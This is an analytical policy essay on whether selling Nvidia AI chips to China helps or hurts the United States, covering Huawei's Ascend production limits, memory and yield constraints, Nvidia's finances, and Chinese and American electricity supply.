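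Huawei is trying to make switching easier. It has published the code for many parts of CANN and is connecting Ascend to PyTorch and vLLM. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, also has circuits that support the way CUDA programs divide work among many threads. Earlier Ascend chips lacked these circuits, which made programs written for Nvidia harder to adapt.

### Training models on Huawei's chips

Training is a harder test of chips than inference, because thousands of them have to work together for weeks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It then went back to Nvidia. This is good evidence for lock-in, since DeepSeek is one of China's best laboratories.

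Other developers have had more success. In December 2025 China Telecom and Huawei described a family of language models, the largest with more than a trillion weights, that they had trained from start to finish on Ascend chips (*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025)). In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips. GLM-Image is small compared with leading language models, and a model can have a trillion weights without being among the best. The two projects show that developers can complete a long training run on Huawei's chips, but not that they can train a frontier model on them at a reasonable cost.

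In June a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with full training at the time. Moonshot reportedly relied on Nvidia chips abroad for Kimi K3, which came out in July.

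DeepSeek has since become Huawei's most important software partner. On September 30, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main programming tools. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the partnership as a trade in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere, and DeepSeek does the work needed to make them useful. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek is also reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*).

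On December 1 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times presented this as a way for other companies to avoid the slow work of adapting to Huawei's hardware (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound. Once one laboratory publishes a good kernel, everyone else can use it, and it will remain available even if China buys more H200s.

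The next test of China's dependence on Nvidia is DeepSeek's V5 model, which DeepSeek plans to train on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). If it succeeds, CUDA will no longer be much of an obstacle to leaving Nvidia for China's best engineers, though smaller companies may still find it easier to stay. Getting the chips may be harder for DeepSeek than training on them. In November, buyers like DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest ones, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

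### Whether Nvidia's sales take customers from Huawei

Jensen Huang says Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it had 34 percent and Huawei had 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Supporters of sales attribute this shift to denial and argue that the customers Nvidia lost are now paying for its competitor's development.

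The unit figures are less favourable to that argument. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China in those six months, about 530,000 (44 percent) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000 (凤凰网, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, 2026). Huawei's gain was about half of Nvidia's decline. IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it counted, and the total may include cheaper graphics cards, so the gap in computing power could be larger or smaller.

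Huawei found buyers even while Nvidia was selling in China. Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H20 throughout 2024, yet Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips that year, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Demand has grown since. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT card, up 20 to 50 percent from two months earlier (China Economic Review, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, 2026). Expensive memory caused much of the increase, but Huawei would have found it hard to pass that cost on if it were short of customers.

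If every Ascend already has a buyer, selling an H200 to Tencent doesn't leave an Ascend unsold and may just let another company get one sooner. The Asia Society commentary argues that H200 sales could also free Huawei to export chips that would compete with American ones abroad. H200 sales would have to be very large for that to happen, because Huawei's customers in China are already waiting a long time for chips.

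Huawei's software experience depends on who uses its chips as well as how many it sells. When a leading laboratory trains on Ascend, its engineers find faults in the chips and software, Huawei fixes them, and the next customer has an easier time. Epoch AI thinks this cycle could eventually make CANN competitive. Selling DeepSeek and a few others enough H200s might slow this cycle, even if Huawei still sold every chip it made. This is the best remaining version of the lock-in argument, but it would have been stronger before DeepSeek started adapting its tools.

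### What limits Huawei's output

Estimates of Huawei's production have varied widely. For 2025, Patel and colleagues put it at 805,000 Ascends, about four times the figure that BIS gave Congress. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds, fewer than White House officials estimated when they approved the H200. Those 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces in a year. By coincidence, that is almost exactly the computing power of the H200s and similar chips that BIS had approved for China by May.

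Epoch AI divided its estimate by the kind of memory each chip uses:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated production in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about a sixth of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and even that figure may be too high. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Most of the foreign HBM comes from a stockpile. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before US restrictions took effect at the end of 2024, and Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the final month, after BIS had announced the rules. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.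 *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in December Huawei asked potential buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to find their own HBM.

Huawei has partly got around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascend AI chips in 2026. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed its 950PR chip for the first stage of inference, processing the prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth. The 950PR made up half of Huawei's production.

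Huawei gets most of its processors from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. It previously got many from the Taiwanese company TSMC, despite American rules, and Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies (pieces of silicon) obtained that way. According to the Asia Society commentary, SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, is about a third of TSMC's for chips of the same generation, and its costs are 40 to 50 percent higher. The commentary gives no source or date for either figure. If the extra cost is for each silicon wafer, a working die from SMIC would cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC.

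A single figure for yield can also mislead, because yield depends on the size of the die. If defects fall at random, then:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Here Y is the yield, D is the average number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a process in which 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, but only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would. Huawei has cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, that would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent.

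Low yields seem to be a problem for Huawei, whatever the exact number. Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of its dies and memory stacks meet their targets, so it sells many versions of the 950 and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory. But SMIC can partly make up for poor yields by using more wafers. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that a small share of its advanced capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies. By November 2026 SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity, so it now has less room to add wafers.

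The tool controls also limit how good each die can be. SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, so it has to build up those patterns in several passes on older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a lead of about two to one through 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced machines before then.

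The export controls have gaps. China can still buy Dutch machines capable of making chips of the 910C's generation. CXMT, its largest memory company, stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, before an expected blacklisting that never came. Huawei also plans to stack one layer of circuits on another, and the export rules don't cover most of the bonding tools it needs, though Huawei doesn't expect an Ascend chip made this way until 2030.

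### Demand for Chinese chips and the supply of them

ITIF, a think tank that opposes broad chip controls, argues that cutting off American chips accelerates Chinese innovation by giving Chinese companies a stronger incentive and a bigger market. Its example in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* is Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC was making in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to China, and by 2022 it had the 910B, which ITIF calls "a slight improvement over the original". This is a poor example of acceleration, because Huawei was already designing AI chips before it lost TSMC and then took two years to produce a slightly better one.

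The controls did give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, but Huawei can sell only what it can make:

chips sold = the smaller of orders and output

Denying China American chips increases orders for Chinese ones, while controls on chipmaking tools and memory reduce how many China can make. In 2026 orders were well above output, so blocking more H200s would mostly have made Huawei's customers wait longer and pay more. Higher prices give Huawei more money for factories, but money isn't its main constraint, because Beijing already supports the industry with national chip funds of 139 billion yuan set up in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024.

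Easing the memory controls would help Huawei far more. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM for all the dies SMIC could make, Huawei would produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. They also noted that in trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM limits but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Denial could do more to help Huawei later in the decade, if its output catches up with demand. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Huawei could use Chinese memory to make chips equal to about 1 million H100s. Companies have already asked to sell China 3.4 million H200s and similar chips. Even if real demand is only a third of that, Huawei alone wouldn't meet it until 2028, although other Chinese chipmakers would help. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents. At that point, losing Chinese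 customers to Nvidia could seriously hurt it.

ITIF would keep the controls on chipmaking tools and relax those on chips, because "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." The policy is consistent, but it weakens the argument for selling chips to keep China dependent on them. The more the tool controls limit Huawei's expansion, the less Washington needs chip sales to hold the company back.

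### What China was going to do anyway

Opponents of sales argue that China won't stay dependent on American chips, however many it can buy. The Asia Society commentary points out that Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors since 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls. On this view, China will buy American chips only until its own are ready. ITIF, which favors sales, describes the same ambition, including a goal of at least 70 percent self-sufficiency by the end of the decade.

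Beijing wanted Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips before the US imposed export controls, but Chinese developers mostly kept buying Nvidia chips until 2025. The controls gave them a commercial reason to switch. DeepSeek probably wouldn't have put so much work into Huawei's Ascend chips if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it needed, though Shan and Patel also mention pressure from within China.

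Both sides cite Beijing's limits on H200 imports. Supporters of sales say the limits show that Beijing fears Nvidia would take customers from Huawei, which suggests that sales do keep Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia. Opponents reply that Beijing is using the limits to prevent that dependence. Both can be right, but the opponents' point matters more for American policy, because chips held in a Hong Kong warehouse don't make Chinese developers dependent on CUDA.

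Beijing's limits on H200s are consistent with China using American chips to fill a gap, since officials were more willing to allow them for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. Such purchases could keep some leading laboratories on Nvidia's CUDA software for a few more years, but Beijing can withdraw permission as soon as it thinks Huawei's Ascend chips are good enough.

Washington has also given Chinese companies reasons not to rely on it. It banned the H20 and then allowed it again within three months, and in November 2026 it restricted Chinese use of foreign data centres. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China had learned it "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". China's dependence would be useful to Washington because Washington could cut off supply, and China wants to avoid dependence for the same reason. A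 steadier American policy might make Chinese buyers less wary, but only if they believed it would last.

### Satellites, supercomputers and other parallels

Commercial satellites are the best-known case of export controls backfiring. Congress put them under the same strict rules as weapons in 1999, after American companies allegedly helped China improve its rockets. A European manufacturer responded by building satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched some of them. American companies lost market share, though a slump in telecoms also hurt them. James Lewis, a former American official who studied the satellite rules at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, has argued that controls backfire when buyers can get the same goods elsewhere.

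That condition doesn't hold for AI chips in China. European companies could already build good satellites in 1999, but no other country is ready to sell China large numbers of chips as good as Nvidia's. The satellite case is a closer parallel to limits on sales to third countries, such as those in the AI diffusion rule. If Huawei had chips to spare, a buyer in the Gulf or South-East Asia might buy from it, much as satellite operators bought from European companies.

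A closer parallel is the American decision in 2015 to stop Intel from supplying processors for Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. A year later China had a faster one, Sunway TaihuLight, built with Chinese processors. But China had been developing those processors for years before the ban, and TaihuLight needed only about 41,000 of them. A government can pay whatever it costs to make that many. Supplying the millions of chips that Chinese AI companies want requires good yields and plenty of memory, which Huawei still lacks.

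The satellite case may be most useful as a warning about export controls on chipmaking equipment. When Washington restricts these exports, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, according to Patel and colleagues. In the meantime, Japanese companies sell China machines that American companies can't, and charge extra for fast delivery.

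## Whether lost sales weaken American research

Export controls also reduce American companies' sales, and some opponents think this will eventually end America's lead. They argue that profits from China pay for the research that produces the next chip, which keeps America ahead. ITIF, the think tank that wants to relax the limits on chips, argues that the American market alone is too small to support high-tech companies that compete worldwide.

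Nvidia's accounts so far give little support to the argument that lost sales weaken American research. Its revenue from Chinese customers fell by more than half after the H20 ban in April 2025, but its research spending rose 64 percent over the following year because sales elsewhere grew quickly. Lost Chinese sales would matter more if demand in the rest of the world fell.

### What Nvidia earned in China

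The October 2023 export limits didn't hold down Nvidia's Chinese revenue for long. Customers based in China and Hong Kong spent $12.3 billion in the year to January 2024 and $25 billion the year after, according to the *Segment Information* note in the company's accounts. Nvidia had replaced its restricted chips with the H20, and demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. China's share of Nvidia's revenue slipped only from 20 to 19 percent.

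The H20 ban did more damage. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the ban began and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion, according to Alpha Spread, a financial data site. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, on top of the $4.5 billion it wrote off for unsold chips and supplies.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Revenue from Chinese customers | Chinese share | Research spending |
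|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $9.7 billion | 22% | $4.0 billion |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $4.0 billion | 9% | $4.3 billion |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $4.6 billion | 6% | $6.3 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $7.9 billion | 8% | $7.1 billion |

Nvidia counts customers by where they are headquartered, so its sales figures for China include chips that Chinese companies use abroad. The figures also include other products, such as graphics cards for games.

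Allowing the H20 back into China did little to restore sales. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of the chips under the licences it received in August 2025, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. That November its finance chief, Colette Kress, said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China (Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025)). The American ban explains the sudden drop in the spring, but Beijing was discouraging purchases by the summer, so lifting every American control wouldn't have brought all the revenue back.

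### How much research the lost profit could fund

The share of Nvidia's research budget that the lost profit could pay for is:

share = S × m × (1 − t) / R

Lost after-tax profit as a share of research spending is S × m × (1 − t) / R, where S is the lost sales, m is the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product), t is the tax rate and R is research spending. For the quarter to July 2025, this is 8 × 0.724 × (1 − 0.153) / 4.29, or 114 percent, so the profit Nvidia expected to lose on the H20 could have paid for all its research that quarter. This is probably an overestimate, because it uses the company's average margin, and the H20 probably had a lower one, as a cheap chip made from an expensive piece of silicon.

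But no company puts all its extra profit into research. Nvidia spent 9.2 percent of its revenue on research that quarter. At that rate, another $8 billion in revenue would have added about $730 million to its research budget, an increase of 17 percent. The next table shows both calculations for three amounts of lost sales.

| Lost sales | Share of research the profit could fund | Increase if research stays a constant share of revenue |
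|---|---|---|
| $8 billion of H20s, quarter to July 2025 | 114% | 17% |
| $2.4 billion of licensed chips, quarter to October 2026 | 14% | 2% |
| $50 billion a year | 111% | 13% |

The second row shows what Nvidia would lose each quarter, after subtracting the 25 percent tariff, if its halt in licensed shipments continued. It uses the previous quarter's research spending. In August 2025, Jensen Huang estimated that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could sell competitive products there, Fortune reported. The third row compares that amount with Nvidia's revenue and research spending in mid-2026. The $50 billion is best treated as an upper limit, since Nvidia still sells billions of dollars of products to Chinese customers every quarter.

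Even the last column may overstate the loss, because Nvidia has far more money than it chooses to spend on research. In the quarter to July 2026 it returned $26 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, 3.7 times its research spending, according to Nvidia (2026). In September its board approved another $150 billion of buybacks, enough to fund more than five years of research at that quarter's rate. Extra profit from China would probably have gone mostly to shareholders or into Nvidia's investments in other companies.

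A better version of the argument rests on market size. Designing a chip costs about the same however many Nvidia sells, so a bigger market makes more designs worth developing. This could affect research even at a company with plenty of cash. But Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to July 2026, and American customers alone spent $60 billion with it in the quarter ending that month, more than all its customers had spent in the same quarter a year earlier. Even Huang's estimate for China is modest compared with that growth.

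### Evidence from thirty chip companies

Nvidia is unusually rich, so its accounts can't settle the question for the whole industry. Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares on September 30, 2024. Schumacher sorted them by whether managers had told investors that their company was affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, the October 2022 controls or neither. Two companies were affected by both.

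Schumacher then compared each group's research spending in the two years before and after the controls, giving every company equal weight so that the largest didn't dominate the average. After the 2019 restrictions, spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies. Patent filings rose 21 percent at the affected companies and 12 percent at the others. After the 2022 controls, affected companies raised research spending by 68 percent and the others by 27 percent. Schumacher couldn't compare patents for the later period because patent offices publish applications only after 18 months. Schumacher found no managers who said the 2019 restrictions had reduced innovation.

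The controls almost certainly didn't cause the larger increase. Washington restricted AI chips and the tools to make them, so the controls affected the companies that gained most from the AI boom. Schumacher gives this as one explanation, along with government subsidies, strong market positions and continued access to the best American customers. The study suggests that any harm was smaller than the benefit of the boom, but it can't show how much the companies would have spent if they had kept their Chinese sales.

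The study may also understate the harm, because companies that the controls had badly hurt might have dropped out of the index by 2024, and managers have reasons to sound confident when they talk to investors. The study ends before the H20 ban. CSIS also cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that American export controls across all industries since 1997 reduced companies' share prices, bank lending, profits and employment. Chip companies may have avoided these effects because their market was growing so fast.

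### ITIF's estimate of the losses

ITIF expects much greater harm from a complete break with China. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) estimated that American companies would lose about $77 billion of semiconductor sales in the first year, and argued that lower revenue would lead to less research and fewer jobs. South Korean companies would gain about $21 billion, European ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion and Japanese ones $12 billion. Companies in mainland China would gain only $9 billion.

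This estimate assumes a complete break, which would end sales of all kinds of chips, including ordinary ones for phones and cars, while Washington's current controls cover a narrow range. Most of the gains in Long's model go to companies in friendly countries, which could replace American suppliers only if their governments didn't impose the same limits. In AI chips, none of these companies has a product that could replace Nvidia's in large numbers.

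Losses could also grow after the period either study covers. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* describes China's efforts to remove American technology from its supply chains. It argues that within a few years the cost to American industry may do more harm to national security than the controls prevent. Customers who have redesigned their products around another supplier may not return when the rules change. This danger is greater for American companies that make ordinary chips or chipmaking tools than for Nvidia, because they can't count on the AI boom to replace their Chinese customers.

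### Selling the chips to someone else

A lost sale costs Nvidia little if another customer wants the same chip. Suppose an AI chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000 in China. If nobody else wants it, losing the sale costs Nvidia $30,000 in profit. If an American company will pay $35,000 for the chip, the lost sale costs Nvidia $5,000, and if the company will pay $40,000, it costs Nvidia nothing.

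In 2026 Nvidia was much closer to the last case. In August it forecast 70 percent revenue growth for the next fiscal year and warned of memory shortages (Global News, *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*, 2026). It also told customers that server prices would rise more than 15 percent early in 2027, according to TNW (2026). On November 17, the day Kress said licensed shipments to China had stopped, she raised the growth forecast to 75 percent (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026).

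The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China and few others wanted such a weak processor. Nvidia later recovered only $180 million of the $4.5 billion it had written off. ITIF reasonably complains that Washington punished Nvidia for following rules that Washington then changed. Giving companies more notice would have prevented much of that loss without allowing any more sales.

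If demand fell, Nvidia would lose close to the full $30,000 on each lost sale, but it could still afford its research for some time. If revenue halved from the July 2026 level and the gross margin dropped to 60 percent, Nvidia would still make about $29 billion of gross profit a quarter, enough to cover its $7 billion of quarterly research spending. The larger risk is its $390 billion of purchase commitments to suppliers. If a tenth of those supplies became worthless, Nvidia would lose $39 billion, more than a year's research spending.

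Some of the current demand also depends on Nvidia's own money. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI developers that may use its chips. If investors lost confidence in those developers, Nvidia could lose customers and the value of its investments at the same time. Chinese buyers would then be worth much more to Nvidia, but they might already have moved to Huawei. Keeping some sales to China open now could help protect Nvidia against a slump, provided Beijing allowed the imports.

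Using sales to China as insurance against a slump would shrink the American lead in computing power. American companies would add chips more slowly in a slump, so each shipment to China would remove more months of that lead. Nvidia would therefore have the best commercial reasons to sell when its sales did the most to help China catch up.

### Making American AI the world's standard

Many supporters of sales also want American chips, cloud services and models to become the world's standard. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology, from chips to applications. Countries that build their hospitals, banks and government services on these products would find it costly to switch, so American companies would earn lasting revenue and Washington would gain some influence over how others use AI.

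Selling chips to China serves only part of this aim. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that supports strict controls, says the main barriers to foreign AI there are Beijing's censorship and its rules on where companies keep data (FDD, 2025). Selling H200s to Alibaba may keep its programmers using Nvidia's software, but it won't bring Chinese customers to OpenAI's models or Microsoft's cloud. It could also help Alibaba offer better models and cheaper cloud services in Indonesia or Brazil, where American companies are competing for the same customers.

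Nvidia is already doing well outside the United States and China. Europe plans several large AI data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, which TNW expects Nvidia to supply. Nvidia has also announced national projects in Japan and South Korea and 35 new supercomputers in Europe. While chips are scarce, sending them to these customers does more to spread American technology than sending them to China, where the government is trying to replace them. ITIF's warning that controls push other countries towards Chinese suppliers applied mainly to the AI diffusion rule's caps on about 120 countries, including Israel, India and Singapore. The Trump administration has since dropped those caps.

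American companies face more competition in models. Chinese open-weight models are now also popular abroad, judging by Qwen's downloads and the OpenRouter ranking, although FDD called American AI "the default choice globally" in September 2025. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who can switch easily and often look for low prices, so we can't infer from its ranking what most businesses or consumers use.

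Nvidia can profit from the success of Chinese models. It has adapted DeepSeek and Qwen models to run well on its desktop computers, and in November it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models (secwatch.observer). When a Brazilian company runs Qwen on Nvidia chips, Nvidia gains a sale and OpenAI may lose a customer. Sales to China could therefore increase the market share of American chipmakers while reducing that of American model developers. Policymakers who want to promote "American AI" have to decide which of the two industries matters more.

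Supporters of sales also worry that Chinese models will spread the use of Chinese chips. Nvidia warns investors that open models could reduce demand for its products if developers run them on competitors' hardware. If DeepSeek designed its models mainly for Huawei's chips, a company in Malaysia that wanted to use DeepSeek might buy Huawei's hardware too. This is unlikely to happen on a large scale while Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers in China, and Nvidia can adapt any developer's open models to its own chips. It could become a real problem around 2030 if Huawei has enough chips to export by then.

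The January 2026 licensing rule limits sharing the weights of models trained on licensed chips, which might allow chip sales without strengthening Chinese models abroad. But Alibaba could get around the limit by running its existing services on the licensed H200s and training its next open model on the chips this frees up.

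## Power supply and talent as the basis of a lead

Supporters of a durable lead want Washington to concentrate on power plants, transmission lines, faster permits, skilled immigration and public research. American Global Strategies, the consulting firm of former Trump national security adviser Robert O'Brien, proposes one version of this programme. Its paper *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues that success depends more on continued American breakthroughs than on slowing China, and that export controls on general-purpose AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness".

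Most of this programme would help American AI whatever Washington decides about chip sales. But it works too slowly to make up for a large sale, because grid connections and doctorates take years, while chips can arrive in months. China generates more than twice as much electricity as America and could power every chip that companies have asked to sell there.

### Electricity output in both countries

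More electricity lets a data centre run more chips, but it does nothing for AI if no chips are available.

The Chinese figures below come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), except those for new capacity, which come from Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). The American figures come from the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026) and *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and one gigawatt running all year produces 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

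| 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated | 10,575 TWh | 4,430 TWh |
| Growth over 2024 | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Extra electricity generated | about 480 TWh | about 120 TWh |
| New generating capacity | 543 GW | 38 GW, plus 15 GW of batteries |

China added 14 times as much generating capacity as America but only four times as much output. Part of the difference is that the American capacity figure leaves out rooftop solar panels. China also used its older plants less. The capacity of its thermal plants, which mostly burn coal, grew by 6.3 percent while their output fell by 0.7 percent. On average they ran at just under half of capacity, so they could generate much more if data centres needed it. Energy Connects reports that Goldman Sachs analysts expect China's spare capacity in 2030 to exceed three times the power demand of all the world's data centres.

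The increase in China's electricity output in 2025 was equivalent to 55 GW running around the clock. The world's AI data centres needed about 30 GW at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. But factories, electric cars and other users will take most of China's new supply. The research firm BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for 6 percent of the growth in Chinese electricity demand from 2024 to 2030, compared with 38 percent in America.

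Growth in America's power supply has picked up. Developers planned to add a record 86 GW of capacity in 2026, including 24 GW of batteries. Generation in August was 6.8 percent higher than a year earlier, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), though the weather can distort a single month. For the whole year, IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecast that demand would grow by close to 2 percent in America and 5.5 percent in China.

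### Waiting for a connection

*Why American data centers can't plug in*, published in Works in Progress, argues that America's main problem is connecting new data centres to the grid, not a general shortage of energy. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, expects data centres' annual electricity use to rise by about 300 TWh by 2030. Spread over five years, that increase is about half the rate at which American generation grew in 2025.

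New power plants also wait to connect, because the grid operator first studies whether its lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades they need. The typical time from a plant's request to the start of operations rose from 22 months for plants finished in 2008 to 55 months for those finished in 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025). Many applicants never build anything. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, the American Public Power Association reports, citing the laboratory's 2026 edition.

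Federal regulators changed the process for connecting power plants to the grid in 2023. Grid operators used to take requests in order of arrival, but many now study them in groups and remove weak projects earlier. Developers who gave up in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months in 2024. The median wait for completed plants fell from 5.5 years in 2025 to 4.8 years, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Three large grid operators have also opened temporary fast tracks for plants they need urgently.

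Rabobank found that a data centre takes one to two years to build but may wait three to seven for a grid connection. Many companies therefore plan to generate their own power on site, mostly from gas. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generating equipment, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. It expected only about 3 GW of American data-centre capacity to be powered on site by the end of the year, so most of the equipment ordered is not yet producing power.

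David Fishman, a Shanghai-based energy consultant, told Bloomberg in a report carried by Energy Connects that connecting a new data centre in China is "a non-issue". This is one expert's judgement, but it is consistent with China's spare capacity.

American Global Strategies blames slow permits for much of the American delay and complains that Congress has "only tinkered at the margins". Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them. But he also opposes renewable energy, and clean-energy projects have been cancelled or delayed. Solar, wind and batteries make up 93 percent of the capacity planned for 2026, so this opposition works against the aim of adding power quickly.

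Transmission will probably take the longest. RAND's *Strategic Imperatives in the U.S.-China Technology Race* (2025) reports that at least 70 percent of American lines are over 25 years old and that the country is short of people experienced in building large projects. In July 2026 the Department of Energy was still consulting on where the grid most needs new lines, in its *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026).

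### How much power the approved chips need

An H200 uses up to about 700 watts. If every chip BIS had approved for China by May were an H200, the chips alone would draw:

879,868 × 700 watts = 616 megawatts

A data centre needs much more power than its chips do. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of each server multiplies the chips' power by 1.53, other computing equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply the result by 1.4:

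616 × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 1,500 megawatts, or 1.5 GW

The multipliers come largely from newer Nvidia systems running at full load, so they are only approximate for the H200. The next table applies them to three sales volumes, assuming the chips run all year.

| Chips | Power for chips alone | Power for whole data centres | Share of China's 2025 output | Share of US 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
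| 65,000, roughly the number sold by October | 46 megawatts | 0.1 GW | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 879,868 approved | 616 megawatts | 1.5 GW | 0.12% | 0.30% |
| 3.4 million requested | 2,380 megawatts | 5.8 GW | 0.48% | 1.15% |

China generates enough electricity in 11 hours to run all the approved chips for a year. Even the largest chip volume in the table would use less than half a percent of the country's output. Local supply can still be a problem. The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would need about 1 GW, which helps explain why the city can't simply switch them on.

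The low price of China's electricity matters less than the amount available. Solar power in the west of the country can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. An H200 and its share of the data centre use about 15,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so the cheaper power would save about 3,600 yuan ($500) a year. The chip and its share of a server cost almost $40,000 even before Chinese prices tripled.

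### Whether chips or power hold each country back

China is short of chips, with high prices and long waits, while its coal plants run below capacity. Beijing also wants data centres to absorb surplus wind and solar power, according to Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026).

But some Chinese data centres sit mostly idle. Beijing encouraged companies to build in the west, where land and power are cheap, and local governments competed to attract them. The Strategist reports that some of the resulting sites use only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. They have electricity and buildings but lack the fast connections to the big eastern cities, skilled workers and local customers needed to make their computing power useful.

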